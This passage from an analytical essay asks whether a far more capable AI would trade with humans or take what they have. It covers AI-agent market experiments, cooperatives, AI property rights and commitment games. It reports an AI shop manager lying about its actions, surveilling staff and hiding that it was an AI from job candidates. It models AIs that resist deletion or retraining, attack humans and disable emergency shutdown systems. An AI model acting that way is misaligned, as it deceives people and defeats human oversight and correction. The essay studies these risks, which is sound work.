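Economists have made a broader case that AI will make all kinds of deals cheaper. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor performance at very little cost. An agent can ask for many quotes at once and keep checking on a supplier for months. Most models of bargaining assume that both sides want to settle quickly because their time is valuable. An AI agent is limited by computing power rather than time, so it could start haggling over a summer rental a year and a half ahead. With lower transaction costs, some deals that are now too small to be worth the trouble would go ahead.

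In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their wishes and bargains for them. A delivery truck's agent could pay a street's residents to put up with its fumes, or choose another route if they asked too much. If a factory planned to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could agree on a joint price almost instantly. Krier thinks legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies.

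ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis of a British research programme, takes up Krier's example of the truck and proposes to build the tools such agents would need. One tool would let a lender prove it had deleted a customer's financial history after deciding on a loan. ARIA has nearly £50 million for the programme and plans a site in the UK where AI agents will run organisations, trade with each other and sell real products.

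All three works describe agents that act for humans. Shahidi and colleagues explicitly set superintelligence aside, Krier warns against picturing AGI as a "single omniscient brain-God", and ARIA contrasts its many representatives with "an all-powerful, all-knowing AI". That choice is reasonable, but it means none of them considers a case where the other party is a dominant agent.

Krier acknowledges that his scheme needs the state to enforce contracts and to decide beforehand whether residents have a right to quiet or their neighbours have a right to make noise. Bargaining works either way, but whoever starts with the right ends up richer. If the residents had no right to clean air, they would have to pay for the truck to stay away. Krier also concedes that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. He suggests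 making government more transparent and using AI to audit it. Those measures may well restrain a government that fears its voters, but it is hard to see why they would restrain an agent with nobody to fear.

Easier bargaining therefore raises T, the dominant agent's gain from trade, without raising C, the cost of taking. It may even lower C, because an agent that can easily check whether people are keeping their contracts can also easily check whether they are planning to resist.

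### What AI agents have done in markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The AI model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. The employees gave the deals an average rating of about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which suggests that it was better at identifying his tastes than his needs.

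This supports the idea that AI systems find people easy to understand. The agents learned enough from a short conversation to make trades that people mostly liked, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues, and Anthropic had not tried to make the market competitive or hostile.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market with AI agents on both sides. The design again leaves out conflicts of interest between people and their agents, so when people do badly, it is because their agents made mistakes.

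A third experiment gives some evidence of how today's AI systems treat their outside option. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) uses a set-up that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested on people in a 2011 study. Experts know more than their customers about what the customers need, as a car mechanic does, and anyone can stay out of the market if that would leave them better off. The AI agents generally took part more often than people had, and their trade was concentrated on fewer experts. They also seemed to give little weight to what they could get by staying out. Some customers kept going back to the experts even though they would have earned more by staying out, and some experts instructed to value efficiency traded at a loss.

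An agent like that would be a fairly safe partner for a weaker party, because it might keep trading even when it could gain more by taking what the weaker party has. But this is a defect in a trader, and developers who want their agents to make money have strong reason to fix it.

### AI systems that hire people

Some AI agents have already hired people. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small vending machine in Anthropic's office and told it to make a profit, according to Willison's *Project Vend*. Andon later decided that vending machines had become too easy, according to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, which it handed to an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000 and the same goal.

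Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions over the phone, paid them when they finished, and left them a review. It then advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time shop workers (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as in effect the shop's chief executive, since it decides what to sell and how much to charge. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, says that Luna makes most daily decisions without human input but asks "the Board" for help when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy.

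Luna has not always managed the store well. KTVU mentions that it muddled staff schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna also lied about what it had done in the store, kept watch on employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error.

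Even so, Luna got through every stage of a deal, from searching for a partner to checking the work, so dealing with humans is already easy enough for some jobs. The shop is weaker evidence of what would happen if the AI were dominant. Luna hired painters because it can't paint, and its workers are better than it is at the things it pays them for, whereas the worrying case is an AI that is better than humans at everything.

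Luna's employees also don't depend on Luna for fair treatment. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. When one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Andon asked Luna to review the case. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. If that guidance came from Andon, its staff seem to have favored a harsher penalty than Luna first did.

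### Easy to deal with but no longer needed

An AI that understands exactly what people are offering may still not want to buy it. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published on 9 November 2026, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

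Humans still did better on most of the projects, and the index doesn't cover work that someone has to do in person. But freelance projects are among the easiest kinds of work to specify. The client writes a brief and the worker sends back a file, which makes it easier for an AI to commission the work from a person and also to do the work itself. The jobs that need the least explaining may therefore be among the first that people lose. Luna's painters were harder to replace because Luna had no way to paint the walls, however well it understood the job.

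Being understood can also destroy what made a person useful. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from Friedrich Hayek's argument that a central planner can't run an economy well because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to pass on. A café manager, for example, knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If nobody else can acquire that knowledge, it makes sense for her to own the ovens as well, because she will put more effort into learning local tastes if she can still profit from what she learns after falling out with the head office.

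AI weakens this argument because it can extract such knowledge from sales records, transcripts and recordings of experts at work, and the head office can then copy it. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, α is what the manager's extra effort would be worth if she worked alone, as a fraction of what it is worth when she works with the head office. λ is the factor by which running all the cafés together raises the value of that effort. Once the knowledge can be copied, ownership by the head office produces more in total whenever

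λ > 1 + 3α.

If her effort would be worth half as much when she works on her own, α is 0.5, and running the cafés together has to make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. If her effort would be worth nothing on her own, any gain from coordination is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask which arrangement is most productive. They predict larger firms and managers with less independence, and they don't discuss an AI that takes things instead of trading for them. But copying knowledge matters in that case too, because an AI that has learned everything a person knows has no reason to keep paying for that knowledge. The better the AI understands people, the sooner it reaches that point.

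Easier bargaining helps humans less than one might expect, because it also makes their competitors easier to deal with. The table shows an invented example in which an AI wants to delegate a task worth 10 to it.

| Who does the task | Pay | Cost of dealing | What the AI gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human, while bargaining is expensive | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| A human, once bargaining is cheap | 4 | 1 | 5 |
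| Another AI, once bargaining is cheap | 1 | 0.1 | 8.9 |

Easier bargaining makes the human five times as attractive to the AI as before, but the AI now prefers the other machine. To match that machine, the human would have to work for 0.1, a fortieth of the old pay. Humans might still get the work if the other machines had more valuable things to do. Noah Smith relies on this scarcity.

AI systems may also find it easier to trust each other than to trust humans. ARIA's thesis lists things software agents could do for one another, such as reading each other's code, simulating each other's behavior and committing to a future action in a way the other can verify. A person can sign a contract but has no code that an AI could read to check whether he will keep it. ARIA hopes to use these abilities to benefit humans, but they would be just as useful to AI systems that wanted to do without humans.

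AI agents can trade with each other. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated market for intellectual work, some agents specialised in posting jobs and others in doing them, without being told to, and they formed reciprocal trading relationships. Blockworks reports that in some of Andon's simulations, AI models coordinated their purchases to get bulk discounts from suppliers. No humans were competing for the work in *Diagon*, so it doesn't show that AI systems would prefer to trade with each other rather than with humans.

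### Broken promises and sabotage

Some people would break their agreements with an AI, and a few would try to harm it. Suppose 1% of the people in the valley take the money and then come back to wreck the AI's equipment, each doing damage worth 5. These 100 saboteurs cost the AI 500. With the 200 it paid everyone to leave, the total is 700, more than the 500 that force would have cost.

But that comparison underestimates the cost of force, because people usually resent eviction more than a purchase. If eviction turned 3% of them into saboteurs, force would cost 500 + 1,500 = 2,000. The danger of sabotage is then a reason to pay people rather than evict them, but it is also a reason to kill them, so that they can't retaliate. If killing everyone cost 600, a ruthless enough agent would prefer that to paying people and still facing some sabotage.

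Better contracts would solve part of the problem. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until both sides have done what they promised, and systems that track reputations. These would discourage people who hoped to get paid for nothing, but would do much less to deter someone who wanted revenge and didn't care about the money.

People might also let AI agents bargain for them and then disown the result. In their slides for the chapter *The Coasean Singularity?*, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) predict that if people can escape their commitments by blaming their agents, nobody will let them use agents. An AI dealing with humans would presumably also insist that they be bound by what their agents agree to.

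### Paying people as little as they will accept

An AI that understands people well enough to trade with them may also be able to work out the least they will accept. Suppose three people would work for no less than $10, $20 and $30 an hour, and an hour of anyone's work is worth $35 to the AI. If it has to pay everyone the same wage, its best choice is $20. It then hires two of them and gains $30 an hour, and the first worker gets $10 more than his minimum. If it knows each person's minimum and pays exactly that, it hires all three and gains $45 an hour.

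The workers gain less under individual wages, but they may be safer, just as a weaker party can sometimes protect itself by accepting a worse price. If the AI could gain 40 by taking what the workers had, it would do so under the single wage, but under individual wages it would trade with them instead. However, people in desperate need will sometimes work for less than it costs to stay healthy.

Shahidi and colleagues see a similar problem if firms learn what people have told their agents they want, since firms could then set a different price for each customer. This might make markets more efficient, but firms could also charge more to the people least able to walk away. The customers' agents might hold back information to get a better price.

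In Project Deal, Anthropic tested what happens when one side bargains better than the other. It ran three additional markets only for research, and in two of them each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. Some of that difference probably comes from the agents selling different items, since the gap for identical items is smaller.

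The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals just as fair as other people rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. In this experiment, people with the weaker agent got a smaller share of the gains, but they were content with the results and kept trading, making only about two fewer deals each.

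A clever agent might also change what people are willing to accept. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna didn't tell job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would make them less likely to take the job. The deception was modest, but the candidates might have wanted to know before agreeing.

Inconsistent preferences also let a clever partner exploit someone. Horton and colleagues give the example of a foolish robot that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone can charge it a dollar for each swap, and after three swaps it has what it started with and is $3 poorer. They worry that people will exploit AI agents this way, but human preferences aren't always consistent either.

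People could defend themselves with AI agents of their own, as Krier hopes. Whether this works depends on who controls the agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that customers bring with them and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends them the way a bowling alley lends shoes. A bowling-shoe agent is convenient, but it may steer the customer toward whatever suits the platform. People who relied on a dominant AI for advice about their dealings with it would have the same problem.

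Others might refuse to bargain. Horton and colleagues advise, "Never haggle with a robot", because it doesn't value its time. They expect job applicants to dislike interviews with an AI, since the firm could be interviewing thousands of other people at no cost. But Shahidi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which job seekers did better with AI interviewers than with human ones, so people may get used to them. If they don't, their distrust will make some deals harder to reach, even if the AI speaks their language well.

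### How much depends on the size of the gap

The objection that the weaker party may get bad terms applies even when the gap in ability is small. Opus and Haiku were close enough in ability that many people couldn't tell which had done better for them, yet the prices still differed. A larger gap would make it easier for an AI to read and steer people. Replacing people with cheaper substitutes doesn't require superintelligence either, because a machine that is only as good as a person can replace that person if it costs less to run and deal with.

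The risk of sabotage becomes a weaker reason not to deal with humans as the capability gap between AI and humans grows. An AI not much more capable than humans might reasonably fear a few determined saboteurs. A far more capable one could probably catch most of them before they did any damage, so it would lose less by trusting people, but it would also find it easier to take what people had.

The objection that humans will have nothing useful to sell depends heavily on how far AI advances and whether it improves at everything. Conitzer describes an AI that is vastly faster than humans or better at engineering but still understands some things less well. It could be strong enough to overpower humanity and still need people for what it couldn't do, at least until someone built a better one. He also considers an AI that surpasses humans at every intellectual task but has no access to what it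 is like to be human. People could sell it knowledge it had no other way to get, but only if the AI, or someone it had to please, wanted that knowledge.

If the gap between AI and humans is large enough, even communication may fail. In one of Conitzer's stories about humans who serve ants, the humans manage to tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infectious disease to them. An AI might likewise understand every human offer, while humans couldn't understand some of its offers. They could still sell it their labour by the hour. But if it promised to leave their valley alone in return for permission to do something they had no concept of, they wouldn't know what they were giving up.

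## How a weak party can make itself worth dealing with

The people in the valley could improve their position before any AI made them an offer. If they acted together, the AI would deal with one partner instead of 10,000, which would raise *T*, its gain from trade. They could also find someone to bargain for them or look for a way to hold the AI to its promises. Weaker parties have long tried these approaches with stronger ones, and how well they work depends on what made the weaker party a poor partner.

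### Selling together

Small sellers can make themselves worth dealing with by selling together, but this spreads only the costs they can share. Suppose again that a buyer gains $5 on each unit and spends $200 finding and vetting a seller. The buyer would lose $50 by dealing with a farmer who has 30 units. If six such farmers sell through a cooperative, and the buyer has to vet only the cooperative, the buyer gains 180 × $5 − $200 = $700. But if $160 of the $200 goes on inspecting the farm itself, dealing with six farms costs 6 × $160 + $40 = $1,000, which is more than the $900 the buyer would gain from their crops.

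*Finding Missing Markets (and a Disturbing Epilogue)* (Ashraf, Giné and Karlan, 2009) describes a randomised trial in Kenya in which an organisation called DrumNet helped groups of smallholders grow export crops and arranged their sales to an exporter. After a year, farmers who had newly taken up these crops had higher incomes. A year after the trial ended, the exporter stopped buying because the farms did not meet European requirements. The farmers had to sell to middlemen and defaulted on their loans, and DrumNet collapsed in the region. Grouping the farmers had made it easier to trade with them, but each farm still had to meet the standard.

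Pooling also seems to do least for the smallest sellers. *Impact of Cooperatives on Smallholders' Commercialization Behavior* (Bernard, Taffesse and Gabre-Madhin, 2008) found that Ethiopian cooperatives got higher prices for their members' grain, but members did not on average sell a larger share of their harvest. In contract farming, a buyer agrees in advance to take a farmer's crop and often supplies seed and advice. *Contract Farming for Improving Smallholder Incomes* (Ton, Vellema, Desiere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the evidence and found large average gains in income, but warned that these figures are probably too high because researchers seldom study schemes that fail early. The farmers with contracts also tended to have more land or other assets than their neighbours.

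An AI would need cooperatives less than a grain buyer does, because it has to learn only once how people communicate and what they are good at. Banding together might help people more by letting them withhold their work as a group. But a strike hurts an employer only if nobody else can do the job, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that workers and unions lose leverage once AI alternatives exist.

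### Brokers and AI delegates

A broker can reduce the time and effort each deal takes, as well as the effort of setting it up. The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* puts the speed of human language at roughly forty bits a second, whether someone is reading, speaking or listening. An AI that deals with a person directly has to wait for them. If it deals instead with an AI delegate that already has the person's preferences, the two AIs can settle the terms at their own speed.

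The Cosmos Institute announced an experiment with such delegates at a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, in June 2026. Everyone staying for more than a day was to have an AI agent that could propose dinners, introduce people with shared interests and negotiate community decisions. As in the other experiments with AI agents in markets, these agents act for people of roughly equal power.

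Ammann's *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* distinguishes the effort of bargaining from the effort of working out what one wants. A delegate that misunderstands its client may get an excellent price for the wrong thing. The delegate must also be loyal. If it earns 1 for bargaining honestly, and the dominant agent offers it 2 to accept terms that leave its client 5 worse off, both the delegate and the dominant agent gain from the bribe. Clients can discourage this by paying for results, but only if they can tell a good result from a bad one. In Anthropic's market experiment, the people with the weaker agent could not tell the difference.

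The stronger side may also choose which broker to recognise. The small group of Cherokee who signed away the nation's land in 1835 had no authority to do so, but the United States accepted their signatures because it suited its interests.

Ammann hopes that people and loyal AIs will form coalitions too strong to be worth attacking. The coalitions would raise *C*, the cost of taking, by investing in secure software, early warning of epidemics and other defences, and the gains from cooperation would attract members. The plan depends on AI improving fairly gradually and on no single party getting far ahead for at least several years. It also depends on present methods being able to produce powerful AIs that are essentially on people's side. They may be able to, but an AI that could stand up to a dominant agent on people's behalf would itself be dangerous if its loyalty failed.

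### Rules that cover everyone

A general rule of property removes the need to judge each occupant's worth. In the earlier example, a builder gained 5 from each site, and it cost 4 to find out whether the occupants would make good partners. If the occupants had registered their title, the builder could check the register at almost no cost. But the rule protects everyone with a title, including the 70% of occupants who are worth nothing to the builder, so a selfish builder needs some other reason to accept it.

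The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a legal order everyone accepts matters most, because people could then retire and live off their property (summarised in Mohseni, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, 2026). Powerful agents would need such a law to keep the peace among themselves, and they might find it simplest to let it cover humans too. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar case for a contract under which AIs would own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they run on. It argues that AIs would value the contract as protection against each other as well as against humans. Ammann adds that existing property rights may be a convenient focal point, an arrangement that parties can settle on because each expects the others to.

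This is the only proposal here that could protect people who have nothing left to sell. But powerful agents could uphold the law among themselves and exclude humans from it, as colonists in Australia did when they respected one another's land titles but denied that the people they had taken the land from ever owned it.

Whether powerful agents would gain by excluding humans from the law's protection depends on how much that would damage the law for everyone else. Suppose the law is worth 100 to these agents and humans' property is worth 5. Seizing the property leaves them worse off only if it makes the law more than 5% less valuable to them, perhaps because each of them starts to fear being next. If they robbed the weakest AI, the second weakest would have good reason to worry. The line between AIs and humans is much clearer than the line between one AI and the next, so robbing humans might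 not worry any of the AIs.

Humans would be safer if AIs had a financial stake in human property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated everything its victims owned and often went after wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent to these merchants could not get their money back, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. An AI that had lent to human firms, or owned part of them, would have a similar reason to object if another AI seized those firms. The example is only partly encouraging, because the Inquisition continued despite the damage to trade.

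Even secure property rights protect only what people still own. A reader of the post *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which discusses the article of the same name, asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing something. Hanson's retired humans could manage without such an advantage, as long as they did not have to sell their assets to pay for food and energy.

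### Bargaining before the usefulness runs out

People have most to offer an AI while it still depends on them, so they might use that time to bargain for later protection. Suppose their work is worth 8 a year to an AI for the next ten years and nothing after that, while their land would be worth 5 a year to it. They agree to work for less if the AI promises to leave them the land for good. For ten years the AI has no reason to break its word. From the eleventh year on, it can gain 5 a year by taking the land, and the people can't take back the work they have done.

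An AI's promise to humans must still bind it after it has stopped needing them. Mohseni draws on the theory of conflict to explain why this is difficult. When one side is gaining power, the other can't count on it to honour the present deal later, and so may choose to fight before the balance shifts. The United States often reopened treaties with Native Americans once it was strong enough to get more.

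*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back on it would be impossible or leave one much worse off. A commitment is credible if others believe it will be kept. A court could bind the AI if somebody could enforce the court's judgment, and other powerful AIs could bind it if they were willing to punish it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might build a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Using it would hurt an AI more than people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. However, the AI would have a strong reason to find and disable the system, and would have years to do so.

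The power to make binding promises can also make a party easier to threaten. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure weaker countries if it had AI powerful enough to overpower them. One danger is that rivals could coerce the United States into making promises once it is able to bind itself, so the paper favours commitment mechanisms suited to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

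Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, objects that humans could not distinguish an AI that would keep its word from one that would not. He imagines people who have confined an AI and offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. They don't fully understand its mind, but they think there is a 50% chance that it will keep the deal. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than waiting for the next AI, so they release it. But they would also have released an AI that planned to break the deal, because it would have looked the same to them. An AI therefore gains nothing by being honest and loses half the universe.

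The argument can be put more exactly. Let *h* be the chance that people release an AI that will keep its promise, *c* the chance that they release one that will cheat, and *s* the share it promises them. Honesty pays the AI only if

*h*(1 − *s*) > *c*.

If people ask for half, an honest AI has to be more than twice as likely as a cheat to pass their inspection, but if they ask for 1%, it has to be only about 1% more likely. People who asked for very little would need much less insight into the AI's mind. They would still need some, and an AI that knew how they planned to inspect it could prepare. The calculation also assumes that the AI does not change after the inspection.

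Soares adds that anyone who understood an AI well enough to verify such a promise could probably build one that wanted to treat people well without getting anything in return. He seems to be right when the bargain trades one enormous favour for one enormous promise. In ordinary commerce, the parties usually avoid such bargains by exchanging a little at a time.

### Making peace pay through small trades

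Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose using small trades to keep the peace between humans and AI. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain it, and the AI can't own anything or enforce a contract. If the AI has goals of its own, being deleted or retrained would stop it from achieving them, so it has a reason to resist, and humans who expect resistance have a reason to act first.

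They model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

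Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help a little. Humans could then make an AI work mostly for them but leave it with 1,500 of the 5,000 that a one-sided attack brings in. The AI would obey, because it would get only 1,000 from a war, and humans would keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this depends heavily on the numbers. If the attack brought in 3,999 instead, giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave humans with less than 3,000.

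A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would not work either, since the winner of a war could ignore or destroy the courts. Salib and Goldstein propose instead letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model of such a deal, each side gets 3 if both keep to it and 1 if neither does. Without a court, a party that takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the other gets nothing. With a court, the cheat has to pay compensation and gets only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the agreement.

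Each trade earns each side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly and fight only once. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides therefore do best by keeping the peace.

This conclusion assumes, oddly, that a party that attacks loses everything it has earned from trade. In the worked example in the appendix, each side earns 4 per trade, or 12 over three trades, while a successful attack brings 10 whenever it happens. But an AI that traded twice and then attacked would presumably keep the 8 it had already earned and end up with 18. Its reason to hold back therefore depends on how much trade it still expects, not on past trades.

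On that reading, the AI will keep the peace only if it always expects at least 1,667 more trades. If each trade carries a 0.1% chance of ending the relationship, the AI can expect only about 1,000 more. Those are worth 3,000, less than the 5,000 needed to deter it, so it attacks. It also attacks if it values each trade 0.1% less than the one before. Salib and Goldstein write that such discounting would just mean more trades were needed, but at a discount rate above 0.06% per trade, even endless trading is worth less than 5,000.

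In another respect, the model understates the value of peace, because it leaves out the 3,000 that each side gets from its own resources when nobody attacks. If that is added, trade has to make up only 2,000, which takes 667 trades. More seriously, the model leaves out what captured land and energy would go on producing. If they brought the AI 4 in the time it took to earn 3 from a trade, trade would never catch up.

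Peace and mutual attack are both stable outcomes, because each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans mean to cooperate. The gesture is more convincing because humans would be giving up some of what they could get by force.

Some experts worry that such rights would outlaw the off-switch. If so, the rights might increase *T* but also reduce *C*, because an AI would have less to fear from attacking people who could not legally shut it down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights conflict with one another all the time, and that courts could balance an AI's rights against human safety in the same way. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every human right, because they think humans would be less safe if AIs had a right to improve themselves,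 reproduce or keep their affairs private.

### What happens when humans stop being useful

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme depends on humans having something to sell. If humans have nothing to sell, "private law rights will generate no human safety". The two sides could still trade resources, but only until each had what it wanted.

Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay valuable for a long time, for much the same reason that Noah Smith gives. In their example, an AI wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It hires people to look after its machines so that it can spend its computing time on primes instead. As in Smith's argument, this works only if the AI is short of chips rather than energy. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might overcome an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors. But it might equally invent robots that look after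 the machines for less than it costs to feed a person. And since there are infinitely many primes, the AI would always have a use for more land and power, including the land and power that people need to live.

In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked Salib what would happen if both sides could see that AIs were going to become far more powerful. Salib agreed that if they could predict a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would expect a war then, and so would have reason to start one now. For peace to last, both sides need to believe that trade might go on indefinitely.

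Filan also raised the possibility that wages would be too low to live on, or that jobs would be too hard to explain to a person. Salib accepted that either problem could prevent trade from helping people.

Mohseni's model shows how useful humans would have to be. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output per unit of resources that an AI could still produce if it gave humans nothing. An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them at most a share 1 − *θ* of all resources, because beyond that it would do better without them. Suppose people need 10% of resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that this is also enough to keep them working. They can get it by trading as long as *θ* is below 0.9. Even if the AI were a million times more productive, people could still get their 10% as long as it would lose more than a tenth of its output per unit of resources without them.

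Once *θ* reaches 1, people can get their 10% only by being able to destroy more than 10% of what the AI could produce. Damage worth 20 is a fifth of the output of an AI that produces 100, but only 2% of the output of one that produces 1,000. Mohseni assumes without proving that AI will depend less on humans as it becomes more capable, and notes that new tasks for people might keep appearing. If the assumption is right, only an AI that cares about people will leave them as well off as before. Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war, so a peace that leaves humans much poorer than they are now could count as a success in their model.

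Salib and Goldstein intend their scheme for AIs of very roughly human ability. They say that rights make no difference to an AI that can easily overpower humanity and has nothing to gain from trade, and that an AI might use its rights to become that powerful. To prevent this, they suggest laws that forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or to get better at the things humans still do best. Such laws could keep humans useful for longer, but an AI would have to obey them when it had most to gain by breaking them.
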